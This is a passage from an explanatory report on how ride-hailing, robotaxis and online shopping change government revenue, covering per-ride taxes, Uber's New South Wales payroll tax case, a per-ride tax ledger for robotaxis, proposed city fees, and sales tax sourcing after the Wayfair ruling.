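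The fall in taxi medallion prices is a measured loss, but mainly for the owners. The city mostly lost money it had expected to receive. Competition from the apps doesn't explain the whole drop. Lenders had pushed prices up with loans that a taxi's earnings couldn't support, so prices would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee restructured loans for indebted owners, which could cost it money on top of the lost income.

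Auction money also differs from a tax base because a city can sell each medallion only once. New York lost occasional large sums, which creates a shortfall in a budget that has already counted them, but not the same shortfall every year. Annual license fees and taxes on resales are closer to a regular tax, and they brought in much less.

Cities and airports should collect less from meters and garages because a passenger who takes an Uber to a restaurant or the airport doesn't pay to park there. Airports are the most exposed because they earn a lot from parking and car rental, but they also control where drivers pick up passengers, and most large ones now charge ride-hailing companies a fee for each pickup. A city that owns a downtown garage has no similar point at which to collect a fee. Its parking receipts also fell when the pandemic sent office workers home, so it is hard to say how much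 of any later shortfall is due to ride-hailing.

### Charging for each ride

Several governments responded with a new tax on rides. San Francisco voters approved the Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax in November 2019, and it took effect in January 2020. The rates are 1.5% of the fare for a shared ride and 3.25% for any other, according to the San Francisco Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)*. The ride-hailing company files the return and pays the tax every month. The tax applies to rides in driverless cars but not in ordinary taxis.

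The tax applies to rides that start in San Francisco, and only to the part of the trip inside the city. On a $40 ride to the airport with a quarter of its distance in the city, the company would owe 3.25% of $10, or about 33 cents. To avoid measuring each trip, the company can instead treat half the fare as taxable on every ride that leaves the city, which would double the tax in this example.

The city controller forecast that the tax would raise $30 million to $35 million a year, but collections have been much lower. After a 2% deduction for administration, half the money goes to the city's transit agency and half to the county transportation authority, which pays for crosswalks, bike lanes and traffic calming. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) reported in its audited accounts that it received $8.5 million in fiscal 2024 and $9.3 million in fiscal 2025, which implies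 that the whole tax raised about $17 million and $19 million in those years.

Forecasts have since settled at a similar level. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2025) raised its estimate of its share for fiscal 2026 from $8.8 million to $9.8 million. In *Adopt the Proposed Fiscal Year 2026/27 Budget and Work Program*, Fong (2026), the authority's deputy director for finance, projected $9.8 million again for fiscal 2027. At that level, the whole tax would raise about $20 million, a third below the bottom of the original range.

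The pandemic emptied the city's streets two months after the tax began. The city also taxed every ride in a zero-emission car at the 1.5% rate until the end of 2024, less than half the usual rate for a solo ride. That discount can't explain much of the remaining gap, because the forecast for fiscal 2026, the first full year without it, is only about 6% above what the authority received in 2025. The gap more likely exists because the controller's forecast was based on a pre-pandemic city with more rides.

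At those tax rates, $19 million a year means that passengers paid between $580 million and $1.3 billion in taxable fares. The tax revenue is small for a city that expects about $1.4 billion from its business taxes.

Other places charge a flat amount. In 2019 New York State began adding $2.75 to app rides that touch Manhattan south of 96th Street, or 75 cents for a shared ride. The state expected the charge to raise more than $400 million a year for public transit. Since January 2025 passengers have also paid $1.50 toward the new toll on driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. New York also charges sales tax on app rides, but not on yellow taxi rides.

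In 2020, Chicago introduced a downtown surcharge that it expected to raise an extra $40 million a year, and it has since changed the details. Georgia introduced a statewide fee the same year, set at 50 cents a ride, or 25 cents for a shared ride. The fee replaced sales tax on rides, which would have come to $1.78 on a $20 fare at Atlanta's combined rate of 8.9%. The table compares the charges as they first applied and leaves out New York's sales tax and its later toll.

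| Place | $20 solo ride | $10 shared ride |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $0.65 | $0.15 |
| New York, Manhattan south of 96th Street | $2.75 | $0.75 |
| Chicago, downtown on a weekday | $3.00 | $1.25 |
| Georgia | $0.50 | $0.25 |

A percentage charge raises less per ride when fares fall. If competition cut the $20 fare to $14, San Francisco would collect 46 cents instead of 65, while New York would still collect $2.75. If inflation pushed fares up instead, the percentage would keep pace and the flat fee would slowly lose value. Most of these charges pay for transit or streets and add little to the general budget, where money from medallion sales and parking often went.

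### Uber's payroll tax in New South Wales

New South Wales tried to tax the largest part of the fare, the money that goes to the driver. The state's payroll tax applies to wages, and Uber's drivers work as contractors, but the state has had a rule for contractors since 1985. It copied the rule from Victoria, where employers had been escaping the tax by turning their staff into contractors. Victoria's government told its parliament in 1983 that "the pay-roll tax base has been eroded considerably during recent years".

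Under the New South Wales version, a business that obtains a person's work through a "relevant contract" counts as an employer, and whatever it pays for that work counts as wages. Exceptions include contracts where the labor is secondary to the use of the contractor's own equipment.

The state's revenue commissioner sent Uber six payroll tax assessments for the financial years 2015 to 2020, totalling A$81.5 million before interest. At the 5.45% rate of the time, that implies about A$1.5 billion in taxable payments to drivers. If a driver received A$15 of a A$20 fare, the tax would be at most 82 cents, a little over 4% of the fare. Uber would owe it even in a year when it made no profit.

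Uber objected in April 2021, and the commissioner rejected the objection in August 2022, according to International Business Times' *High Court Rules Uber Owes $81 Million in NSW Payroll Tax* (2026). Uber then went to court, where it and the commissioner disagreed about almost every step of the rule.

Uber argued that passengers, not Uber, received the drivers' work. Both its contracts stated that Uber didn't provide transport, and drivers could ignore any request, so in its view it sold drivers a service that found them customers. It compared itself to a barrister's clerk, who finds work for a barrister, collects the fees and keeps a cut, though the barrister doesn't work for the clerk.

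In the *Respondent's submissions* (2026), the Chief Commissioner of State Revenue replied that Uber was more than a passive go-between. It set the fare without asking the driver, chose its own fee, told drivers to take direct routes and keep their cars clean, and could ban those who broke its rules. Each trip also entitled Uber to its fee. The commissioner argued that a driver serves both the rider and Uber, just as a shop assistant serves both the customer and the employer. The commissioner rejected the comparison with a barrister's clerk because a clerk's contract doesn't govern how the barrister argues a case.

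Uber said the fare belonged to the driver from the start and that it only passed the money on. It argued that the driving would have been the same if passengers had paid drivers directly and drivers had then paid Uber its fee. The commissioner replied that Uber controlled the whole arrangement, including the price and the deduction of its fee, and paid drivers for their trips.

Uber argued that parliament meant the rule to catch disguised employment, and that its drivers weren't former employees relabelled as contractors. The commissioner pointed out that the law doesn't require a contract to resemble employment, and that Victoria's government had expected its version to cover some genuine contractors.

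Uber also relied on the exception for contractors' equipment, saying the driving was secondary to the use of the driver's car. This was its weakest argument, since a passenger who books a ride wants someone to drive.

In September 2024 the Supreme Court of New South Wales canceled the assessments. The judge accepted that drivers supplied a service to Uber, but held that the money it sent them wasn't payment for work because Uber was acting as a collector of fares, as the law firm Mallesons explained. In August 2025 five judges of the state's Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. The High Court, Australia's highest, agreed in December to hear Uber's appeal and heard argument on April 8, 2026, according to its case page for *Uber Australia Pty Ltd v. Chief Commissioner of State Revenue*.

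On November 4, 2026, the High Court ruled against Uber by six votes to one and ordered it to pay the commissioner's legal costs, according to EconoTimes' *Australia’s High Court Upholds Uber’s A$81.5 Million Tax Assessments* (2026). Five judges held that drivers had agreed with Uber to drive to particular standards, and that Uber obtained their services for its own business. They also rejected the argument about the car (Carolino, 2026, *High Court affirms NSW court’s denial of Uber’s payroll tax appeal*). Chief Justice Stephen Gageler reached the same result in separate reasons, describing the rule as part of a long effort by the states to protect payroll tax when the form of a contract hides a working arrangement. Justice Simon Steward dissented.

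The ruling covers payroll tax only and doesn't make drivers employees for other purposes, but it could still affect many other companies. After the 2025 appeal, Wallace, McCarthy and Moran (2025) warned in *Uber tax headache*, a law firm article, that businesses using contractors might owe payroll tax in every Australian state and territory except Western Australia. Revenue offices were already reviewing payments to contractors, according to *On a ride to the High Court*, by another law firm, Clayton Utz.

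The sum averages less than A$14 million a year, a small fraction of 1% of the state's payroll tax, though the bills for later years could be larger. But the case shows how a platform can enlarge a tax base. A taxi owner with two drivers falls below the payroll tax threshold and owes nothing. Uber pays thousands of drivers, which puts it far above the threshold, so the state can tax work that it could not have taxed when small operators did it.

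American states have disputed drivers' status as contractors mainly to fund unemployment insurance. In 2022 Uber paid New Jersey $100 million in unemployment and disability contributions and interest for drivers it had treated as contractors. The state had originally sought about $650 million.

New South Wales has won the right to tax Uber's payments to drivers, but the tax depends on fares passing through Uber. The commissioner accepted that if passengers paid drivers directly, Uber would make no payment for the state to tax. A platform could therefore try to avoid the tax by charging drivers a subscription and letting them collect their own fares, although it would then have to rely on drivers to pay the subscription. Uber would also owe none of this tax on rides in driverless cars, because it would have no driver to pay.

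## What do governments gain and lose when a taxi has no driver?

Ride-hailing services still used drivers, whose pay was the largest part of the fare that a state could tax. A robotaxi has no driver, so the whole fare goes to companies, which spend most of it on cars, software, insurance and electricity, and a little on the people who clean, charge and repair the fleet.

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American robotaxi operator. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

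The best figures come from California, where operators must report their trips to the state. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Ride-hailing is still far larger. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter, while Lyft (2026) reported 262 million across all its markets in the second quarter.

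### Drivers' pay so far

Robotaxis have probably taken some work from drivers already, though the evidence is better on trips than on pay. Gridwise (2026), a company that tracks drivers' earnings, found that human drivers' trips per hour fell 5.32% in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, compared with 2.56% nationwide, in data through 2025. Robotaxis may not explain the whole difference, since five large cities can differ from the rest of the country in other ways. Pay per trip has risen, reaching a record average of $15.78 before expenses in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy*.

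The effect on the tax base depends on the total that all drivers earn. Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

In Atlanta, where riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, the drivers' union says members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since the service began in June 2025. The union has no combined figures, only members' accounts and screenshots of their earnings, and it accepts that higher gas, insurance and repair costs may have played a part, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says human drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money", but also that Uber is recruiting fewer of them there. Both sides could be partly right,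 and the state could still lose revenue. If Uber had 10% fewer drivers and each earned 3% more, their total pay would fall by about 7%.

Research summarized in UCLA Anderson Review suggests that adding driverless cars to a ride-hailing fleet need not harm drivers and might help them, depending on how the platform assigns rides. This is less reassuring where the operator runs its own app, as Waymo plans to do in Atlanta from early 2028.

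### The taxes on one $20 ride

Suppose a five-mile ride within one city costs $20 before tax. With or without a driver, the car travels ten miles in total, because it also has to reach the passenger and find the next one. Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026, and human-driven ride-hailing cars also drive almost half their miles without one, according to Streetsblog California's *Why robot driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers* (2026).

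The state has the same income, corporate and sales taxes as in the earlier example of $1 million in wages, plus a fuel tax of 30 cents a gallon. The city has a 1% property tax, San Francisco's 3.25% ride tax and no wage tax.

The human driver gets $15, as in the earlier Uber example, and spends $5 of it on the car, which gets 30 miles per gallon of gasoline. Those proportions are realistic: one Phoenix driver who grossed $65,000 in 2025 kept about $40,000, according to The Rideshare Guy's *What Gig Workers Earned in 2025*. The driver pays income tax on the remaining $10 and spends it in the state. The ride-hailing company makes a 50-cent profit.

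The robotaxi is electric and charges the same fare. On each ride, the operator makes $2 in profit and pays $2 to local cleaners, technicians and depot staff. Its remote staff work in another state. Its depot serves 200 cars and adds $5 million to the city's taxable property. Each car gives about 4,700 such rides a year, which matches the 46,675 miles that the average Waymo in California covered in 2025, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*. These figures imply one local worker earning $50,000 a year for every five or six cars.

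| | Human driver | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on the driver's pay | $0.50 | $0 |
| Sales tax on the driver's spending | $0.21 | $0 |
| Income and sales tax from depot staff | $0 | $0.14 |
| Fuel tax | $0.10 | $0 |
| Parking fees | $0 | $0 |
| Tax on the company's profit | $0.03 | $0.12 |
| Property tax on the depot | $0 | $0.05 |
| **Subtotal** | **$0.84** | **$0.31** |
| City ride tax | $0.65 | $0.65 |
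| **Total** | **$1.49** | **$0.96** |

The two governments collect 53 cents less when the car has no driver. The state loses 58 cents because the driver paid tax mainly to the state, and the city gains 5 cents because the depot pays it property tax. A city that taxes earnings would lose revenue too. At Columbus's rate of 2.5%, it would lose 25 cents in tax on the driver's income and collect 5 cents from the depot staff.

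The $2 of profit is the least certain entry. If losses or fast write-offs reduced it to zero, the operator would pay no corporate tax, and the gap would widen to 65 cents.

The depot is a more dependable tax base because an operator can't move it far from its customers, as a retailer can with a warehouse. Robotaxis charge at central depots and earn no fares on the way there. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to run such fleets, gives the range of Waymo's electric Jaguars as roughly 250 miles. The average California robotaxi covers about 128 miles a day, so it needs charging every day or two. The depot may still add little to the tax base if its site was already a taxable warehouse.

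Remote staff would add little tax revenue even if they lived in the state. Waymo's remote team helped its California cars about four times per 100 rides. If helping took ten minutes each time and the worker earned $24 an hour, the pay would come to 16 cents a ride and the tax to about a penny. Some of the work may be done much farther away. At a hearing on Oregon's robotaxi bill, a legislator asked about Waymo's use of support teams in the Philippines, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill*.

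These figures leave out taxes on the vehicles. In a place that taxes business vehicles by value, a 1% tax on a $100,000 robotaxi would raise another 21 cents a ride at first, and less as the car aged.

It also assumes that every robotaxi ride replaces a ride with a human driver, and that the driver then earns nothing. The loss would disappear if the driver found other local work at 75% of the old pay, or if about 36% of robotaxi rides were trips that nobody would otherwise have taken. Rides that replace bus trips would offset less of the loss, because the transit agency loses a fare.

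### Would a small charge on each ride cover the loss?

In the example, a charge of 53 cents on driverless rides alone would offset the two governments' lost revenue. A charge that also applied to rides with human drivers would not offset any of the loss, because the governments would collect it with or without a driver. San Francisco's tax appears in both columns for this reason.

Many drivers pay less income tax than the amount assumed in the ledger. Suppose someone drives full-time, gives 3,000 rides a year and has no other income. The Surge Report, a newsletter for drivers, lists the 2026 federal deduction as 72.5 cents per business mile (*Issue 200*, 2026). At ten miles a ride, the driver deducts $7.25 from the $15. If the state also exempts the first $12,000 of income, the driver owes about $560 for the year, or 19 cents a ride. A 50-cent charge would bring in more than twice as much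 as this driver's income tax.

The gap in the ledger depends heavily on the state. In a state with no personal income tax, it shrinks from 53 cents to 13. Oregon taxes most middle incomes at 8.75%, so a driver with another job there could owe about 88 cents on the $10, which a 50-cent charge wouldn't cover.

Even a charge that raises as much as the lost tax doesn't return the money to the same budget. The state loses the income tax, but most of the proposed charges have come from cities, which tend to reserve the proceeds for transit or for retraining drivers. The state's general fund, which pays for schools and health care, would still be short. The charge also wouldn't make up for lost business in local shops or the public cost of supporting drivers who can't find other work.

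### The missing fuel tax and parking fees

In the Eno Center article, Awad Abdelhalim, a transportation researcher at MIT, estimated a different kind of loss. Waymo had 1,429 vehicles in California in August 2025, and its commercial service covered 66.7 million miles that year. The cars had a passenger on board 54% of the time and were empty for an average of 18 minutes between rides. Abdelhalim calculated that ordinary SUVs driving the same distance at 22 miles to the gallon would have generated over $2.7 million in fuel taxes. Parking for the 3.5 million hours the cars spent between rides would have cost $17 million to $27 million at downtown rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

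The fuel tax figure is arithmetically correct, but the loss occurs because the cars are electric, not because they are driverless. Fuel tax is owed on gasoline whether or not a car has a driver. The figure also includes about $560,000 in federal tax, at 18.4 cents a gallon, so California's own loss is nearer $2.1 million. Many ride-hailing drivers use hybrids, and at 45 miles to the gallon the state would have collected only about $1 million.

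Automation still matters because it electrifies the most heavily used cars first. A bill in the U.S. House would charge every electric car a flat annual fee, and Abdelhalim objects that a commercial fleet would pay no more per car than a household that seldom drives. A $200 annual fee, for example, would cost the average California Waymo less than half a cent a mile, compared with about four cents in the fuel tax estimate.

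The parking figure is a much weaker measure of what driverless cars cost a city. It equals roughly $5 to $8 for every hour between rides, but those hours include the drive to the next passenger, when a car can't park. A human ride-hailing driver with an 18-minute gap usually keeps moving, waits at a free curb or heads for a busier neighborhood, and has little reason to pay for parking. The estimate therefore compares a robotaxi with a private motorist who pays to park all day. Cities lose parking money when passengers leave their cars at home, but this also happens with ordinary ride-hailing. Some of the $17 million to $27 million would also have gone to private garages.

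Abdelhalim's argument about road use holds up despite these objections. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo cars mean way mo traffic* (2026) described a Hunter College study, which found that Waymo's California cars drove 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft cars in New York. Comparing California with New York makes human drivers look more efficient than the California evidence does. But Waymo's ratio has since risen to 0.92, based on its 47.9% share of empty miles in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars preparing for new territory.

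Abdelhalim proposes a per-mile charge on commercial robotaxi fleets, which already track and report their mileage. The charge would raise money in proportion to use and make it expensive to circle without a passenger. The Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* argued that such a charge should cover all ride-hailing trips, with or without a driver. That is the better design for funding roads and discouraging congestion, because a car without a passenger takes up the same street space whether or not it has a driver. But to replace the tax that drivers paid, the charge has to be higher for driverless rides.

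### What cities have proposed

Washington, D.C., came closest to a charge specifically for robotaxis. A bill that Councilmember Charles Allen introduced in May 2026 would have charged operators 15 cents for every mile, with or without a passenger. It would also have set a $1 million application fee and a $5 million permit fee, compared with the $5,500 a human-driven ride-hailing service pays, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*.

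The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that industry leaders objected to the mileage tax and to a cap on fleet size, and that business and community groups suggested a per-trip fee instead. Waymo was more worried about the cap. Its head of public policy in the east, Matt Walsh, said the company was "supportive of the council member's intent to fund workforce transition programs", according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer*.

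On November 10 Allen published a revised bill (Rogers 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). It halved the mileage fee to 7.5 cents, replaced the $5 million permit fee with $750 per vehicle, and allowed 200 cars per operator and 800 citywide. After administrative costs, half the money would have gone to transit. For the first three years, the other half would have been split equally between retraining drivers and transportation for people with disabilities.

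The council's transportation committee voted down the bill on November 12 (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*), so the District has neither commercial robotaxis nor a tax on them.

The fee would have raised little. If all 800 cars had covered as many miles as Waymo's do in California, 7.5 cents a mile would have brought in $2.8 million a year, with $700,000 of it going to retraining. Those cars would have done the work of about 1,200 full-time drivers, assuming each driver gives 3,000 rides a year. The retraining money would have come to less than $600 for each of those drivers, in a city where about 35,000 people do gig work.

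If the lower mileage fee of 7.5 cents had replaced D.C.'s existing ride-hailing tax, driverless rides would have been taxed less than human-driven ones. The existing tax is 6% of ride-hailing companies' gross revenue, or $1.20 on a $20 fare. On the example ride, the mileage fee comes to 75 cents at 7.5 cents a mile and $1.50 at 15 cents a mile. Sidley's lawyers found it unclear whether the original mileage tax would be added to the 6% tax or replace it.

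D.C. also has less income tax to lose than most places with an income tax, because Congress forbids it to tax the earnings of people who live elsewhere. When a robotaxi replaces a driver from Maryland or Virginia, the driver's home state loses the income tax, and that state would have received none of the money from the D.C. fee.

Atlanta's drivers want a fee of 50 cents to $1 a ride for a "driver transition fund" that would pay for training and grants. They have also asked the city to bar robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport. Waymo logged 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta through March 2026. At ten miles a ride, the fee would have raised between $270,000 and $540,000. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. A 50-cent fee would take 40 million rides to raise that much. The company argues that the technology will create jobs supporting the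 cars. Uber backs a transition plan for displaced workers and wants networks that combine robotaxis with human drivers.

In July 2026, a council committee in Portland, Oregon, discussed permit, mileage and driver retraining fees without settling on amounts, according to Pickar's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026). Councilor Mitch Green wanted large fees, while Councilor Sameer Kanal preferred to require a human driver in every vehicle. The committee planned to send new rules to the full council in the fall, ahead of the 2027 legislative session.

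Its members were worried about the state. House Bill 4085, which failed in the 2026 session, would have created a state permit for robotaxis and stripped cities of most control over them. A city could have charged robotaxis only if it already charged ride-hailing companies. The League of Oregon Cities wanted a mandatory road fee because electric fleets pay no gas tax.

| Place | Charge | On the example ride | Latest status |
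|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C., May 2026 bill | 15 cents a mile | $1.50 | Revised in November |
| Washington, D.C., revised bill | 7.5 cents a mile | $0.75 | Failed in committee, November 12, 2026 |
| Atlanta | 50 cents to $1 a ride | $0.50 to $1.00 | Request from the drivers' union |
| Portland | Mileage and retraining fees | No rate yet | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| Oregon, House Bill 4085 | City fees, only where ride-hailing also pays | Depends on the city | Failed in 2026 |
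| San Francisco | 3.25% of the fare, 1.5% if shared | $0.65 | In force until November 2045 |

San Francisco's tax is the only one of these that a robotaxi operator pays now. The app company owes the tax when a ride-hailing app arranges the driverless trip, and the operator owes it when selling the ride directly. Atlanta would need a similar rule once Waymo leaves Uber's app.

Minneapolis has considered requiring a human monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car instead of taxing the cars. Its council was due to vote on the ordinance on October 1, 2026, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). The mayor had criticized the measure and could veto it. Such a rule would preserve much of the income tax, but it would also remove most of the savings that make a robotaxi worth running.

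### Where the state won't let a city charge

Most cities that already have robotaxis couldn't copy Washington's bill. More than 16 states have passed autonomous-vehicle laws that override local ones, Pickar reported, and at the end of July 2026 none of the 12 American cities with robotaxis had the power to regulate them.

Florida and Texas have the strictest limits on cities among the examples in *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from NACTO, an association of city transportation departments. Both states prohibit cities from regulating any part of the service. Florida's statute also rules out local taxes and fees on autonomous vehicles, although airports may charge them the same fees as similar services. Texas forbids local franchises and "other regulation" of driverless vehicles. Neither state taxes personal income, but their cities still lose some sales tax and must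 use their general funds to manage the cars.

A state can take over regulation of robotaxis and still allow a local tax, as California has done. The state issues the permits, and cities can't keep a robotaxi company out or limit its fleet. But a 2018 state law allowed San Francisco to tax ride-hailing and driverless trips. Los Angeles would probably need similar permission to do the same.

Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles, and Atlanta's drivers would need the legislature's help to get some of what they want. Washington State and Illinois are still working out their rules, and NACTO expects them to leave cities some authority. Robotaxi bills have failed in both states and in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon and Virginia, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Unions fought many of these bills to protect drivers' jobs. The Oregon bill's defeat left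 Portland free, for now, to set its own fees.

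## What happens to sales tax when shopping and office services move online?

Online sellers have been taking business from local shops for more than 25 years, while robotaxis have carried paying passengers for only a few. Online sellers' share of American retail sales rose from 0.8% at the start of 2000 to 14.5% in mid-2022, according to *Remote Sales Tax* (2022), a report by the federal Government Accountability Office. States lost sales tax on many of these purchases but later recovered much of it, because the purchases were already taxable and states only had to make someone collect the tax.

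### Who collects the tax on an online order

A buyer owes the same tax on a lamp whether it comes from a shop down the road or a website in another state. The shop adds the tax at the till. If a distant seller doesn't, the buyer is supposed to declare the purchase on an annual return and pay an equivalent use tax. Almost nobody does. A 2015 study for Minnesota's legislature found that in the 27 states that let people pay use tax on their income tax returns, only 1% to 2% of returns included any.

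In practice, a state got the tax on a remote purchase only if the seller collected it. In *Quill v. North Dakota*, a 1992 case about a mail-order seller of office supplies, the Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't require a seller to collect the tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. An online seller with no such presence could therefore undercut the state's shops by the full sales tax rate.

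Many large retailers had buildings in most states, so those states could already require them to collect tax on online sales. In 2017, GAO estimated that state and local governments could require sellers to collect 75% to 80% of the tax due on remote sales, and that the rest was worth $8 billion to $13 billion a year. Tax-free online shopping also held down the rates that cities could charge, since a high local rate gave residents another reason to buy online. In *The Internet as a Tax Haven?*, Agrawal found that a one-standard-deviation increase in internet access lowered sales tax rates in large municipalities by 0.15 percentage points, or 16% of the average rate.

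In June 2018 the Supreme Court overturned the physical presence rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, a case against an online furniture seller. South Dakota's law covered sellers with more than $100,000 in sales or at least 200 transactions a year in the state. By June 2021 the District of Columbia and all 45 states with a sales tax had adopted similar rules. Most set the threshold at $100,000, though California, Texas and New York chose $500,000.

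With the ruling alone, states would have had to pursue hundreds of thousands of small merchants, many of them below the thresholds. So nearly every state also passed a marketplace law, which requires platforms such as Amazon, eBay and Etsy to collect the tax on their merchants' sales.

Those laws may not cover AI shopping assistants in every state. Some states, including Maryland, define a marketplace narrowly, as a business that lists the product, takes the buyer's payment and passes it to the seller. Others include sites that list products without handling any money. If a chatbot recommends a lamp and sends the buyer to a small merchant's own website, the chatbot could count as a marketplace in one state but not in another. Where it doesn't count, the merchant may be too small to have to collect the tax.

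### How much revenue came back

Twenty-two states told GAO that they collected $3.2 billion from remote sellers in 2018, and 33 states reported $23.3 billion for 2021. GAO used those answers to estimate a national total of $30.2 billion, about $16 billion of it through marketplaces. The increase since 2018 overstates the ruling's effect, because more states reported in 2021 and the pandemic had pushed shoppers online.

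Fox, Hargaden and Luna, in *Statutory incidence and sales tax compliance*, found that the change in the law alone raised state sales tax revenue by 7.9%. States' general sales taxes raised a little over $300 billion a year at the time, so the gain was roughly $25 billion a year. That is about twice the top of GAO's earlier estimated range, perhaps partly because online sales more than doubled between mid-2017 and mid-2021. Shoppers paid the whole tax through higher prices, and most of the extra burden fell on higher-income households.

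Some sales tax still goes uncollected. Several businesses and advisers told GAO that many sellers don't comply, often because they don't know they have to.

The Wayfair decision lets states require online sellers to collect sales tax, but this helps with automation only when the automated service is taxable. If a retailer replaces its shop assistants with a website, the state can require the retailer to collect sales tax on online purchases, but that doesn't recover the income tax on the assistants' pay.

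### Where the tax on a $100 order goes

Most states with a sales tax also have local sales taxes, so they need a rule for which town gets the local part. Destination sourcing assigns a sale to the place where the buyer receives the goods, while origin sourcing assigns it to the seller's location.

Suppose someone in a small town with few shops buys a $100 coat. The state sales tax is 6% and the local sales tax is 1% everywhere.

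| How the buyer gets the coat | State tax | Who gets the $1 of local tax |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to a shop in the nearest city | $6 | The city |
| Orders from a website that doesn't collect tax | $0 | Nobody |
| Orders online, under destination sourcing | $6 | The buyer's town |
| Orders online from a warehouse in the state, under origin sourcing | $6 | The warehouse's town |

The state's revenue from a sale depends only on whether the seller collects the tax. The city where the buyer used to shop loses its dollar when the sale moves online, unless it has the warehouse. Under destination sourcing, the buyer's town gains a dollar it didn't get when its residents drove elsewhere to shop.

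Using detailed local sales tax records, Agrawal and Shybalkina (2024), in *Remittance Rules and the Distribution of Local Tax Revenue*, found that revenue in the average locality rose 5.4% after the Wayfair ruling and another 5.1% once states made marketplaces collect the tax. Most of the effect came from large increases in small towns and counties. Route Fifty's *Taxing Online Sales Won’t Save Cities From the Retail Apocalypse* (2019) had predicted that cities would see little of the new money, which was about right for larger cities.

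An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Online Shopping Can Redistribute Local Tax Revenue from Urban to Rural America* (2023), used the pandemic's sudden jump in online shopping to study the shift from shops to websites. Smaller, mostly rural places saw faster growth in sales tax, at the expense of urban retail centers. Better enforcement generally softened the losses in the larger places and added to the gains in the smaller ones. Research on Georgia's counties also found a lasting change in who collects the tax, according to the University of Georgia's *Did COVID Permanently Change How County Governments Get Paid?*

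Evidence from North Carolina points the other way. *The Impact of the Amazon Tax on Local Sales Tax Revenue* found that urban areas there gained most from an earlier effort to tax online sales. Both results can be true because cities gain when their many online shoppers start paying tax but lose when people from elsewhere stop coming in to shop. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of a city's trade came from outside.

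### Warehouse cities in California

California uses origin sourcing for much of its local sales tax. One percentage point of the statewide 7.25% rate goes to the city or county where the sale takes place, under a law from the 1950s. According to the *Local and District Tax Guide for Retailers* from CDTFA, the state's sales tax agency, if an online retailer ships from its own stock in a California warehouse and none of its other locations takes part in the sale, the local tax goes to the warehouse's city.

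Local sales tax on orders shipped from outside the state generally goes into a pool for the buyer's county. The county's cities share the pool in proportion to the local sales tax they receive directly. A town that accounts for 2% of that direct tax gets 2 cents of each dollar of local tax on its own residents' orders, and most of the rest goes to nearby cities with more shops.

Best Buy opened a warehouse in Dinuba, a small city in California's Central Valley, in 2009. Dinuba now gets the local sales tax when customers anywhere in the state order from the retailer's website, even if they pick up the goods at a store near home, and the buyer's own city gets nothing. Bloomberg Tax's *California City Revives With Tax Revenue Redirected from Rivals* (2021) reported that Best Buy gets back 50 cents of each dollar, the lawyer who arranged the deal gets 10 cents and Dinuba keeps 40. In the first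 nine months of 2020, Dinuba took in $20.4 million in sales tax, 55% more than in all of 2019.

Eastvale, in Southern California, expected a windfall of $24 million to $30 million after Amazon changed how it allocated tax from its warehouse there. That was enough to cover the city's entire annual budget, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Tax Change Sends Windfall To Some California Cities* (2021). Amazon doesn't take a share of the tax from its host cities, but other online retailers do. By June 2025, the state had records of 27 such contracts, worth $303 million to the companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Car Dealers Outpace Retail Giants With California Tax Deals* (2025).

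If California assigned online sales to the buyer's location, 313 of its 482 cities would gain revenue and 28 would lose it, according to a state tax agency estimate reported in Bloomberg Tax's *E-Commerce Realities Could Mint New California Sales Tax Winners* (2023). The agency had too little data on the other 141. One city would gain 179% and another would lose 82%. The estimate relied on data from the 200 largest retailers, which make 61% of online sales, so it is more reliable for the general pattern than for any single city.

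The rule hasn't changed, although the potential winners far outnumber the losers. Changing the allocation would amend the state constitution, so it needs approval from two-thirds of the legislature and then the voters. A 2024 bill aimed only at the deals with online retailers also failed in the Senate, LAist reported. In January 2026 the League of California Cities proposed a way to divide tax on online sales, which a group of city managers had spent three years working out. League policy, according to Cal Cities' *Revenue and Taxation Policy Committee* (2026), is that the warehouse city and the buyer's city should both get a share.

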